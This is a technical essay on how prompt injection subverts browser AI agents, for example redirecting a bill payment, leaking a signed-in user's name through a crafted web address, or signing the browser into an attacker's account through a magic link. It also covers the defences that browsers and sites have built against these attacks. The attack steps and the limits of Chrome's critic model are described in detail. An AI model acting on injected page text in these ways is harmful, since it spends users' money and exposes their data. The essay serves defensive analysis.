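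CSRF defences do not prevent this theft because they rely on the receiving server to reject unwanted requests. Here the stolen data goes to the attacker's server, which is set up to accept it.

The attack closest to the injected bill payment is what Roesner and Kohlbrenner call cross-origin action forgery, in which one origin uses the agent to act on another, for example by having it fill in and submit a form there. In their demonstration, instructions in an embedded frame led Claude for Chrome to run JavaScript that added "Summary Done!" to the outer page, which had a different origin. This shows that the agent can act across origins, and code that can alter a page could presumably submit its forms too. But Claude asked the user to confirm before it followed the page's instructions, even though the testers had switched on the setting "Act without asking", so the demonstration did not include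 a working injection.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed only the preconditions for data theft on Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. An attack would also need an injection that works on those agents, and they did not immediately find one. Action forgery on these three agents and on Atlas would also need a working injection. The researchers did not make any agent submit a payment or other consequential form on another site. Hossen's runs come closer to demonstrating an attack because the agents completed unauthorized actions, though on purpose-built pages.

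A third attack, chat memory poisoning, needs no injected instruction. Comet could list animals from several pages the testers had visited, so a false statement on one of those pages might well have entered the list. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe a phishing page that gives a false phone number for a bank. An agent might recognize the page as phishing but later repeat the number after losing track of where it came from. A false account number for the electricity supplier could persist in the same way, and the bank would receive that number in a request from the bank's own page.

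*Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on a different layer of two open-source agentic browsers and seven extensions. It shows that an attacker who has already taken over the browser process displaying a malicious page can use the agent to reach other sites.

#### The vendors' replies and later changes

Roesner and Kohlbrenner notified the vendors more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings and replied thoughtfully. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. The Atlas demonstration used a simplified injection, which may explain the disagreement. The paper lists Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity as not having replied, but according to a later account from the University of Washington, where both researchers work, Perplexity also declined the report.

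The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. On their project page, updated in April 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise caution and single out Claude for Chrome because it can run JavaScript in any page.

The products have changed quickly. Gemini gained the ability to type into pages in late January, during the researchers' study. In June 2026 Wang and colleagues still found data moving between origins in Comet and Atlas under attack, although they ran only three trials for each pairing of sites. The next month MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026) reported that OpenAI was closing Atlas and moving some of its agent features to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. OpenAI is therefore retiring the only product on which Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated data theft, but its successor does similar work. By October the extension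 could fill in forms and send messages in the user's own tabs, according to Digital Matters' *The ChatGPT Chrome Extension Now Acts on Your Tabs* (2026). We can't infer from the February results for Atlas how well the extension resists injected text.

OpenAI has also tried to separate the agent from the user's credentials. *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* (Voorhees, 2026) describes a feature, introduced in August, designed to let ChatGPT use sites that require a login without revealing the credentials to the model. This should protect the password from a page that tries to extract it. But once the site has accepted the login, the agent's requests still carry the user's authority, including any payment to the wrong payee.

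### Reused cookies and other people's accounts

Trail of Bits attacked several agentic browsers. It does not name them because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. It sorted the weaknesses by how data moves between the agent's chat, the sites the user visits, the company that runs the model, and the rest of the internet. Two of its attacks resemble CSRF and login CSRF.

The first attack begins when the user asks the agent to summarize a malicious page or attachment. Text in it directs the agent to a service where the user is signed in. The agent loads the service with the user's cookies, finds the user's name in the greeting at the top of the page, puts the name into a web address and opens that address. Anyone who can observe the resulting traffic learns the name.

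Trail of Bits calls this attack functionally identical to CSRF, because instructions from one place use a session that belongs to another. It differs from ordinary CSRF in that the attacker wants to read the response, which an ordinary CSRF attacker never sees. The attack breaks the same-origin policy's ban on reading cross-origin responses as well as exploiting its permission to send cross-origin requests. Sites' CSRF checks would mostly not apply, since loading a page is a GET request.

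The second attack uses a magic link, a sign-in link that a site emails to its user in place of a password. The attacker's page contains injected text and a magic link for the attacker's own account. When the user asks the agent for a summary, the agent opens the link, which signs the browser in as the attacker. Trail of Bits warns that users may then reveal sensitive information because they believe they are in their own account. Barth, Jackson and Mitchell described the same harm for login CSRF in 2008. If the electricity supplier used magic links, for example, a user might save a payment card in the attacker's account.

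Opening a magic link is a GET request, and people normally open one from an email program or a webmail site, so a `none` or `cross-site` label is no cause for suspicion. SameSite does not help either, because the attack relies on the site setting a new cookie and needs no existing one. An attacker's page could also send the browser to the link without an agent, but the user would probably see the other site load. With an agent, the sign-in happens silently while the user waits for a summary.

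A site could make each link work only in the browser that requested it. The attacker's link would then fail in the victim's browser, but a genuine link requested on a laptop would also fail if the user opened it on a phone.

On the browser's side, Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser instance that cannot use or set the user's cookies. This would address both attacks, but the agent could no longer use sites where the user is already signed in. For a task that requires signing in, such as paying a bill, the user could sign in again inside the separate instance, but the agent could then submit the bank's form with the wrong payee, as before.

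### Is this CSRF again?

Many people describe these attacks as a return to the early web. The abstract of a June 2026 conference talk suggests that attack patterns from more than 20 years ago, including CSRF-style actions, may be back (OWASP, 2026). Whether that is true depends on which part of CSRF is being compared.

An agent that sends money to a payee it found on a hostile page is a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler when it overwrote the billing file or a browser when it submits a forged form.

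In CSRF, the attacker's page both chooses the payee and sends the request. The Origin header and `Sec-Fetch-Site` work because identifying the page that sent the request also identifies who chose the payee. With an agent, attacker.example can supply the payee while the bank's own page sends the request. The headers then correctly identify the bank's page as the source, just as they would for a payment the user approved, so the bank can't use them to refuse the injected payment without refusing the approved one too.

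More precise reporting of sources would not fully solve the problem, because the hostile text may come from the same site as the action. Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram user. When the user asked the agent to summarize the latest message, the agent collected contact names or snippets of other messages and passed them to the attacker. The malicious message had the same origin as the rest of the user's inbox. Similarly, a bank's statement page may display payment references that other people wrote.

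Trail of Bits compares this attack to cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker gets a script into a page that a trusted site serves. The harms are comparable, but the main defence against XSS does not stop this attack. Sites prevent XSS largely by escaping what users write, so that the browser displays the text instead of running it as code. An agent reads the displayed text, so the injected text still reaches it.

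Injecting text is less reliable for an attacker than forging a form, because the model may refuse to follow the text, while a forged form works every time on a site that doesn't check for it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's plain instruction failed on three of the four products that could act on pages. However, a bank cannot rely on the model refusing, since it does not choose its customers' agents or have any say in how developers train them.

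Ordinary CSRF is also still a threat, and it can set up an attack on an agent. The security researcher Olejnik describes an attack on ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores notes about the user for later chats. A malicious page uses the user's session cookies to send a forged request that adds a note, which ChatGPT then follows in every later chat, on any device. The page sends this request without involving an agent, so a server that checked `Sec-Fetch-Site` or required a token should be able to refuse it.

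## Signals that a person clicked, or that an agent did

The bill payment the user wanted and the injected one have the same request headers, so a bank might look for evidence of whether a person or an agent pressed the button. Browsers already record human gestures, mainly to stop pages from doing intrusive things like opening unwanted pop-ups. Some newer proposals would instead mark an action as an agent's.

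### How a browser records a gesture

User activation is the browser's record that a user has interacted with a page. Chrome stores it as two bits for each window, according to Chrome for Developers' *Making user activation consistent across APIs*. The sticky bit shows whether the user has ever interacted with the page, and the transient bit shows whether they have done so recently. Clicks, taps and most key presses count. MDN's *Sticky activation* excludes the escape key and browser shortcuts, as well as mouse movement and the scroll wheel, which people often use without meaning to interact with the page.

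The transient bit expires quickly. It lasted about a second in Chrome's original design. Rousso (2022), in *increase transient activation duration to 5s*, changed the limit in WebKit, Safari's engine, to five seconds to match other browsers. Some features also use the bit up. *User Activation v2* sorts features by how strongly they depend on activation:

- Opening a window requires the transient bit and uses it up, so one click can't open a dozen windows.
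- Going full screen requires the transient bit but leaves it in place.
- Playing a video automatically requires only the sticky bit.

Activation can also spread between frames. WebKit's *The User Activation API* explains that a click on a page activates same-origin frames inside it but not cross-origin ones. A click inside a third-party frame also activates the page around it, so clicking an advertisement in such a frame counts as a gesture on the page that displays it.

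These rules work well for pop-ups, where the browser only has to check that someone is present, but they do not tie the gesture to a particular action. If a customer presses a key in the amount field, any script on the bank's page can use the gated features for the next few seconds.

Scripts on the page can read both bits, but the bank's server has to rely on Sec-Fetch-User, one of the four Fetch Metadata headers. The browser sets it to `?1` when a gesture triggers a navigation (loading a page into a tab or frame) and otherwise omits it. Submitting an ordinary form by hand therefore produces the header. But many sites use a script to send the form's contents in the background, which is not a navigation, so the header is missing even though the customer pressed the button. A bank that works this way can't require the header.

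A third signal, `isTrusted`, is a property of each event that the browser reports to a page, such as a click. Under the DOM standard, it is true if the browser generated the event and false if a script created it. A click that a script makes by calling `click()` is also untrusted. But if that click submits a form, the submit event that follows is trusted, because the browser generates it.

### Clicks that software makes

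Programs can control a browser from outside the page through WebDriver, a W3C standard used mostly for testing, or the Chrome DevTools Protocol, which offers similar control over Chrome. Tests are supposed to reproduce what happens when a person uses the site, so both interfaces send simulated mouse and keyboard input to the browser, which turns it into ordinary trusted events.

Simulated input also creates user activation. A shared browser test in Searchfox, Mozilla's index of browser source code, confirms that both activation states are off, has the test driver click the page, and then requires both states to be on. A browser that withheld activation from the driver's click would fail. The DevTools protocol even lets a program run a script in the page and tell the browser to treat the script as user-initiated.

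| How the bank's button is pressed | `isTrusted` on the click | User activation | `Sec-Fetch-User`, if the form loads a new page |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person clicks it | True | Yes | `?1` |
| A program clicks it through WebDriver or DevTools | True | Yes | `?1` |
| A script in the page calls `click()` | False | Only if a gesture occurred just before | Usually missing |

An agent that uses simulated input would therefore pass a test for a human gesture whether it was paying the supplier or the attacker, and an agent that uses a script might fail the test in both cases. Of the seven products Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested, only Claude for Chrome ran its own JavaScript in the page, so the result could differ between products, or even between two steps by the same agent.

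Browser makers have a practical reason to count simulated clicks as user clicks. Otherwise, nothing would happen when an agent pressed a button that opens a file picker or a sign-in window.

While a program controls the browser through WebDriver, the `navigator.webdriver` property is true, and any page can read it. But an agent built into a browser or installed as an extension doesn't need WebDriver, so a false value is poor evidence that a person is present. No web standard requires agent makers to document how the browser marks their agents' input, so a bank that wanted to rely on these signals would have to test each product and retest it after updates.

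### Clickjacking

Clickjacking produced clicks that users didn't intend long before AI agents did. The attacker loads a page, such as a bank's, in a transparent frame and places it over something harmless, such as a button that plays a video. A user who tries to play the video presses a button on the bank's page instead. The security researchers Robert Hansen and Jeremiah Grossman named the attack in 2008.

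In this attack, the user is wrong about what the click will do, but all the gesture signals are accurate. A person pressed the mouse button, the browser generated a trusted event, and the bank's frame has user activation. The CSRF token is also valid because the bank issued the form.

Sites responded by controlling where their pages appear. With the `X-Frame-Options` header, a bank can forbid all framing or allow it only by pages from its own origin. The newer `frame-ancestors` rule, part of the Content Security Policy header, lets the bank list the sites that may frame its pages. Both work by keeping the bank's page in its own tab, where the customer can see what they are pressing, rather than by examining the click.

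A later variant called double-clickjacking works without a frame. The attacker's page opens a window and asks the user to double-click in it. The window closes at the first press, and the second click lands on a genuine page that the attacker has loaded underneath. Sites can make this harder by disabling sensitive buttons until the page detects mouse movement or a key press.

These defences work because a person who can see the payment page will usually notice that it isn't a video. They do little to stop the injected bill payment. The agent opens the bank's page in an ordinary tab with nothing covering it, and the misleading text may be on a page it read several minutes earlier. If the bank waits for mouse movement before enabling the button, the agent can move the mouse too.

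### WebMCP

WebMCP is a proposed interface that lets a web page offer tools to agents, so they don't have to work out what each button does. A bank might offer a `pay_bill` tool that takes a payee and an amount. A site can define a tool in JavaScript or by adding attributes to an existing HTML form (Chrome for Developers, 2026). The name comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data.

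#### What `agentInvoked` covers

When an agent fills in a form through WebMCP, the submit event's `agentInvoked` property is set to true. The page could pass this value to the server with the payment, so it looks like the signal the bank wants.

*Early Feedback from the Angular Team* (Parker, 2026) describes an attempt to add WebMCP support to Angular, Google's framework for building web applications. Parker expected the `agentInvoked` property to be true only when the agent both fills in and submits the form, which happens if the form has the `toolautosubmit` attribute. It was also true without that attribute, when the agent only fills in the form and the user presses the button. François Beaufort, replying for Chrome, confirmed that the property indicates whether the agent filled in the form. He and Parker discussed `agentPopulated` and `agentParticipated` as clearer names.

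A customer who presses the button after the agent fills in the form to pay the electricity bill has at least had a chance to read the payee, but if the agent submits the form itself, nobody may have read it. The property has the same value in both cases. The bank can still tell them apart if it knows that its form doesn't allow automatic submission and that the agent didn't press the button by some other means.

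Parker also found that the browser did not notify the page when an agent filled in a form. Angular updates its own copy of a form's contents only when the browser reports a change, so that copy did not include the agent's values. In Parker's demonstration, the `toolactivated` event arrived only after the form had been submitted. Chrome began sending the usual input and change events in version 148. Parker had asked for this so that applications would not need special code to detect an agent's input. This solves the compatibility problem, but the events do not show that the agent entered the payee.

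A larger gap is that `agentInvoked` covers only forms filled in through WebMCP. An agent can also type into the bank's form and press the button as a person would, and there is no reason to expect the property to be true in that case. In W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), the minutes of a June meeting of the group developing WebMCP, Dominic Farolino pointed out that the browser does not always detect that an agent is driving it.

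#### Asking for the user's input

The WebMCP draft includes a function called `requestUserInteraction`, which lets a tool ask for the user's input while it is running. In 2026 Brandon Walderman proposed replacing it with `requestUserInput`, which would have three modes:

- In `interactive` mode, the page that offers the tool collects the answer.
- In `form` mode, the agent's software displays a form and passes the answer back to the tool.
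- In `url` mode, the user opens a separate address and answers there. This would help when the browser runs on a distant server and the user is typing into a chat app on a phone.

The group discussed whether the agent's model would see what the user enters. Walderman argued that in `form` mode, the agent's software could see the answer without passing it to the model, while in `url` mode sensitive information would bypass the agent entirely. Farolino questioned whether either mode was needed, because a tool can already send the browser to another page. The group agreed to specify `interactive` mode first and keep discussing the others. In September, security guidance from Chrome for Developers (2026) still referred to `requestUserInteraction`.

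In `interactive` mode, a bank could show the payee and amount on its own page and wait for an answer. The answer would reveal more than a gesture flag, but only if it comes from the user. If the agent can press buttons on that page, the browser has to stop it from answering for the user.

WebMCP may help more with the second question about intent, whether the user asked for this kind of action. An agent has less to guess when a tool has a clear name and defined parameters than when it faces a page full of buttons. But a tool's name can still mislead the agent. In *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, Huang (2025) imagines a shop with a tool called `finalizeCart`. If a user only wants to view their final cart and the agent misreads the name, the agent could buy everything in it. Huang asks whether the site or the agent would be responsible, and notes that some people do not consider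 this a security problem.

A tool's parameter list doesn't show where the agent got the values. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises agent makers to compare the arguments of a tool call with the user's prompt before running it. That check would happen on the agent's side, where the bank can't see it.

#### Status

WebMCP is still experimental. The draft, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, has editors from Microsoft and Google, but it is neither a W3C standard nor on the standards track. In May 2026, *Intent to Experiment* (Chromestatus, 2026) requested an origin trial, which lets websites sign up to use a feature before its general release. Chrome approved the trial for versions 149 to 156 and estimated that WebMCP would ship in version 157. The request recorded no position from the makers of Firefox's or Safari's engine. Edge also has a trial, which Microsoft's *WebMCP*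 listed as expiring on November 17, 2026. As of October, Chrome's documentation still described WebMCP as a proposal that could change.

### Signed agent identity

Agents can also identify themselves in the request. The traditional way is the User-Agent header, in which a browser or other program gives its name. Any program can copy this text, so it doesn't prove who sent the request. Web Bot Auth adds a cryptographic signature that a site can check. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 internet standard for signing chosen parts of a web request. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, set up a working group on Web Bot Auth.

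In the early drafts, it works as follows:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one, and publishes the public one in a directory on its own domain.
2. For each request, the operator's software signs the name of the host it is contacting, along with the time of signing, an expiry time, an identifier for the key, and a tag that marks the signature as Web Bot Auth.
3. The request includes the signature, a list of what it covers, and usually the address of the key directory.
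4. The receiving site, or a company such as Cloudflare that filters traffic for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

A valid signature is good evidence that the request came from someone with that operator's private key. OpenAI documented in 2025 that its ChatGPT agent, which then ran in a browser on OpenAI's servers, signed its requests this way. A site could use these signatures to let ChatGPT through while blocking programs that merely copied its name.

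Signing requests is harder when the agent runs in the user's own browser. If every copy of the browser contains the operator's private key, someone will probably extract it and use it to sign other traffic. The operator could keep the key on its server and sign each request there, or issue a separate key to each copy, but either would add complexity.

The minimum signature covers the host but not the body of the request, so for the electricity bill it covers bank.example but neither the payee nor the £84.20. HTTP Message Signatures can also cover the body, through a header that contains a digest of it. This would reveal any change to the payee after the agent sent the request. But injected text changes the payee before signing, so the operator's software signs a request that already names the attacker's payee. The user signs nothing in either case. Unlike these signatures, a mandate, which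 a later section covers, states what the user authorized.

### Should agents have to identify themselves?

The main legal dispute on this question is between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop for its users. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release not to let its AI products use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025.

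#### The case so far

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 the district court ordered Perplexity to stop using Comet to make purchases on Amazon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated that order on August 4.

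Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning. Comet's assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not access it. The law applies to access by a person, and the court considered the assistant a tool, however advanced. It also worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

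The court ruled only on the meaning of "access" in these laws as applied to this assistant, so the ruling doesn't give agents a general right to shop anonymously. In a footnote, the court also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service as a contract. An agent that contacts a site from its operator's own servers might fare differently. Such an agent's requests are also the easiest to sign, so the agents with the strongest position under this ruling may be the hardest to identify.

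Amazon asked the court to reconsider. A software industry association supported the request, arguing that the ruling creates "profound uncertainty" about when operators are responsible for their agents (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court rejected the request on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

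Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon also blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon objected that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods.

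#### For identification

Amazon argues that, to protect its customers, it needs to know which requests come from agents. In its original complaint, quoted in Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon says that attackers can hijack Comet and that Comet presents itself as Google Chrome. Amazon also compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

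The security argument for identifying agents has some merit. A bank that could recognize agents might set a lower payment limit for them or require an extra check when the payee is new. An agent following injected text would probably still identify itself correctly, since the injection changes its instructions but not the software that labels its requests. Identification is therefore more useful here than against bots run by criminals, who have good reason to disguise them.

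#### Against identification

Perplexity holds that an agent inherits its user's permissions, so it needs none of its own. Educated Guesswork, a blog by a former Mozilla technologist, defends the broader principle that users, not sites, should choose their browsing software. On this view, a site that can require agents to identify themselves could require the same of ad-blocking browsers, and then refuse them.

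The blog also points out that disguises like Comet's are common. Sites have long used the User-Agent header to withhold features from unfamiliar browsers, so browsers imitate popular ones. Chrome's string mentions Mozilla and Safari, and Vivaldi and Brave often identify themselves as Chrome. The practice is less sinister than Amazon's complaint suggests, although it leaves Amazon unable to tell when an agent is shopping.

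Amazon also has commercial reasons to control agents. An agent can skip the sponsored products that sellers pay Amazon to display. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and others joined, points out that Amazon's own shopping agent, Rufus, does not let users compare prices across sites. If Amazon can exclude agents that do, its customers lose a way to find cheaper products elsewhere.

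According to the blog, security alone probably does not explain the lawsuit. Its argument is that ordinary browser vulnerabilities can do as much damage as prompt injection, and Amazon does not sue browser makers over them, though injection could be a bigger problem if attacks turn out to take little money or effort. Some of the attack text could also be on Amazon's own site, for example in product photos, and blocking other sites or knowing the agent's name would not remove it.

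#### Assistive technology

People with disabilities often use software that reads pages aloud or presses buttons for them, and sites can have trouble telling this software from an agent. EFF warns in its brief that Amazon's reading of the CFAA would let sites forbid screen readers, password managers and accessibility features. The Ninth Circuit's decision reduces this danger, at least for tools that work like Comet's assistant. But the brief was about liability for access that a site prohibits, and a rule that only required AI agents to identify themselves would be narrower.

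Such a rule would still need to define an agent. In the WebMCP draft, a page's tools are meant for assistive technologies as well as AI agents, and a blind customer might well use a browser agent as their screen reader. Labelling that customer's requests could reveal their disability to every site they visit. For much the same reason, W3C's design principles for the web advise against revealing that someone is using assistive technology. Parker also compares agents to screen readers, and argues that website developers should have no more say over agents than over screen readers.

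An exemption for assistive tools would protect disabled users, but then a bank could not treat an unlabelled request as proof that no agent was involved. Requiring a label only for high-risk actions such as payments would limit the disclosure, but it would still affect disabled customers when they pay their bills.

### The signals on the bill payment

Suppose the bank uses a WebMCP form that lets the agent submit it, and that the agent follows the WebMCP path, presses the button with simulated input and signs its requests. The bank would then have the fullest set of signals these mechanisms can provide:

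| Who enters the payee, and who presses the button | User activation | `agentInvoked` | Operator's signature | Did the user ask for this payee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer does both | Yes | False | None | Yes |
| Agent does both, using the user's payee | Yes | True | Valid | Yes |
| Agent does both, using an injected payee | Yes | True | Valid | No |
| Agent enters an injected payee, customer presses the button | Yes | True | Depends on the product | No |

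User activation is the same in every row, although a person pressed the button in only two. `agentInvoked` and the signature are better at showing that an agent took part, but each has the same value in the second and third rows, so, like the request headers, they can't distinguish the theft from the bill payment.

The attack in the last row would work even against a perfect detector of human clicks. The gesture is genuine and the customer did ask for a payment, so the answer to the first two questions about intent is yes. But the money still goes to the attacker unless the customer notices that the payee is wrong.

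## Limits the browser places on the agent

A bank can't see the task the user gave the agent or the pages the agent read before it opened the payment form. The browser and the agent's software have access to both, so they are better placed to detect that a payee came from a hostile page. They can also restrict what the agent does, even if no one detects the attack.

Injected text could redirect the £84.20 in two ways. It could send the agent to an unrelated site where the user is also signed in, such as an online wallet at https://wallet.example, and have it pay the attacker from there. Or it could let the agent go to the bank as the user asked but have it enter the wrong payee, as in the injected payment of earlier sections. A browser can block the wallet site without checking the payee, but it can't block the bank's site because the user's task requires it.

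### Training and its success rates

Developers train models to keep to the user's task when a page contains instructions, and some attack success rates published in 2026 are very low. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the technical report that accompanies the model, describes large gains over Opus 4.8 in resistance to injection, including in browser use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that the card's results for browser agents include no successful attacks in 129 test scenarios. VentureBeat gives figures from the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, which cover agents that operate graphical interfaces in general, not only browsers.

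| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Same Gray Swan test | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% |
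| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% |

In the Opus 4.6 results, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would already be 1 − (1 − 0.178)¹⁰, or 86%. The attempts were therefore not independent, and some scenarios probably resisted almost all of them. But an attacker who can post text on a popular page can make a great many attempts with almost no effort.

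Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Real attackers don't choose attacks at random, since they keep what works and drop the rest. Anthropic tries to allow for this. Its earlier tests of its Chrome extension used an adaptive attacker that tried and combined many techniques already known to work.

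A model can also resist every injected instruction and still act on false information. If an invoice contains a false account number, an agent that faithfully follows the user's instruction to pay it will copy that number. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes six scenarios in which the attacker changes data that the user's task depends on but gives the agent no instructions. Without any other defence, Opus 5 did what the attacker wanted in 40% of runs, the newer Opus 5.5 in 53%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 80%. These rates are rough, because each model had only 30 runs.

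Another option is to scan pages for injected text before the agent acts on them. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on pages resembling X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms, with 100 contaminated and 100 clean pages of each type. None of the five had both a low miss rate and a low false-alarm rate. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the contaminated pages but flagged between 6% and 44% of the clean ones. BrowseSafe missed between 41% and 64% of the contaminated pages.

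### Chrome's planner and critic

Google assumes that injected text will sometimes get through to the model that reads web pages, so it has a separate model check that model's decisions. Nathan Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes the process:

1. The planner, a Gemini model, reads the task and the page and proposes the next action. Google trains it on known attacks and uses a technique called spotlighting, which directs the model to favour instructions from the user and the system over anything on the page.
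2. The User Alignment Critic, a separate model also built with Gemini, receives metadata about the proposed action but no unfiltered web content. It judges whether the action serves the user's stated goal.
3. If the Critic approves, Chrome carries out the action. If it vetoes the action, it sends feedback to the planner, which tries again or, after repeated failures, returns control to the user.

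A classifier also checks each page for injected text while the planner is working, and can block actions based on that page.

The Critic's task is easier than the planner's because it only approves or rejects what the planner proposes. A hostile page can't send input to the Critic directly, but may still influence it through those proposals, because the planner has read the page.

For the bill, the Critic might well veto a payment at wallet.example if the user had told the agent to pay through the bank. Nathan Parker does not define what counts as metadata, so it is unclear whether the Critic could catch a wrong payee at the bank. If the metadata includes the text the agent is about to type, the Critic could compare the payee's name with the one in the task. But a careful attacker would keep the supplier's name and change only the account number. The user probably never mentioned an account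 number, and the Critic can't look it up on the invoice because the invoice is web content.

### Agent Origin Sets

The Critic reviews individual actions. Agent Origin Sets limit where the agent can act at all, and Chrome enforces them in the browser. For each task, a gating function decides which origins are relevant and sorts them into two sets:

- **Read-only**: the agent may receive content from these origins but may not act on them.
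- **Read-writable**: the agent may also click and type on these.

Content from any other origin never reaches the model, so the agent would not see a typical advertisement in a frame. When the planner tries to open a new origin, a variant of the Critic checks the origin's relevance before Chrome adds it to a set and starts the navigation. The same check applies when a page navigates by itself. Chrome also limits model-generated web addresses to known, public ones, because an agent could leak data by putting it in an address.

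In the bill example, the gating function could make the supplier's site read-only and the bank read-writable. The wallet would be in neither set, so Chrome would block the agent from acting there even if injected text had completely taken over the planner. The sets can't stop the agent from paying the wrong payee through the bank, because the bank has to be writable for any payment to go through and the sets don't limit what the agent writes.

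#### What has shipped

Google had only previewed Chrome's agentic features when Nathan Parker's post appeared on December 8, 2025. The first version of the origin limits was simpler than the full design, tracking only the read-writable set. Auto browse, which lets Gemini open sites and click for the user, launched on January 28, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026).

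*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), a Chrome Enterprise post from August, describes the Critic as part of auto browse. It says Google is "extending" Chrome's isolation of sites by limiting the agent to origins relevant to its task. It doesn't mention the read-only set, so it is unclear whether Google had shipped the full two-set design by then or was still working on it. Chrome also now marks the agent's background page visits as agent actions in the browsing history.

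#### Who decides what is relevant

Neither post gives the rule the gating function uses to decide whether an origin is relevant, so nobody outside Google can work out in advance whether a request to pay a bill would make the user's wallet, webmail or a price-comparison site writable. By contrast, anyone can apply the same-origin policy by comparing two addresses. If the gating function admits too many origins, the wallet attack works, and if it admits too few, the agent can't finish ordinary tasks.

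Google's approach has some merit, because tasks vary too much for a short fixed rule, and Google says it will adjust the function as it learns how people use the agent. It also pays up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate serious breaches of these boundaries, so outsiders can at least test the results. Nathan Parker describes the architecture as something that can be "audited and reasoned about". That seems fair for how the browser enforces the sets, but less so for how it decides which origins belong in them.

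### One chat, one origin

Trail of Bits proposes a rule that needs no judgment about relevance. The browser keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the chat, and counts each attached file as an origin of its own. What the agent may do next depends on the length of that list:

- With no origins listed, the agent may send requests anywhere.
- With one origin listed, it may send requests only to that origin.
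- With several listed, it may send no requests, because there is no way to know which origin influenced the model's output.

Web search returns text from many sources at once, so under this proposal the agent could search only while the list was empty.

If the agent reads attacker.example first, the rule confines it to that site, so it can't reach the wallet or the bank. This stops both forms of the attack without anyone recognizing the injected text. But if the agent first reads the invoice on the supplier's own site, the rule also stops the genuine payment. The payment works only if the user supplies the payee and amount and the agent goes straight to the bank. Even then, a payment reference written by another customer could steer the agent, because the reference is on the bank's own origin.

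Trail of Bits presents the rule as a long-term idea that needs more research, and it has not published any tests of the rule. It argues that an agent could still do useful work on a single site under the rule. But many tasks people would want to give a browser agent involve two sites, including Google's example of collecting ingredients on one and filling a shopping cart on another.

### SOPGuard

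SOPGuard, by Wang and colleagues, tries to avoid this problem by tracking where each piece of text came from instead of tracking the whole chat. It would let an agent read the supplier's site and then use the bank, and would intervene only if text from one was about to go into the other.

#### How it tracks text

SOPGuard adds three steps to the agent's loop:

1. **Labelling.** When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text in a database with the page's origin.
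2. **Propagation.** When the agent produces new text, such as a summary, SOPGuard asks the agent's model which stored items it used. The new text receives all of their origins. An average of figures from two sites, for example, carries both sites' labels.
3. **Check before writing.** Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard looks up the text's origins. If any of them differs from the page's own origin, it pauses and asks the user to approve or deny the action.

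Text derived from items with origin sets O₁ to Oₙ gets the union of those sets, O = O₁ ∪ … ∪ Oₙ. SOPGuard pauses if O contains any origin other than that of the page the agent is writing to.

Propagation is the difficult step. SOPGuard could label every new text with every origin in the chat, but this would produce constant false alarms. Asking the model which origins apply is more precise but relies on its judgment. Wang and colleagues measured the model's accuracy by dividing the number of origins in both its answer and the correct answer by the number in either. With text from two to ten origins, GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3 scored at least 0.955 on average. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored lower but stayed above 0.9 with up to eight origins.

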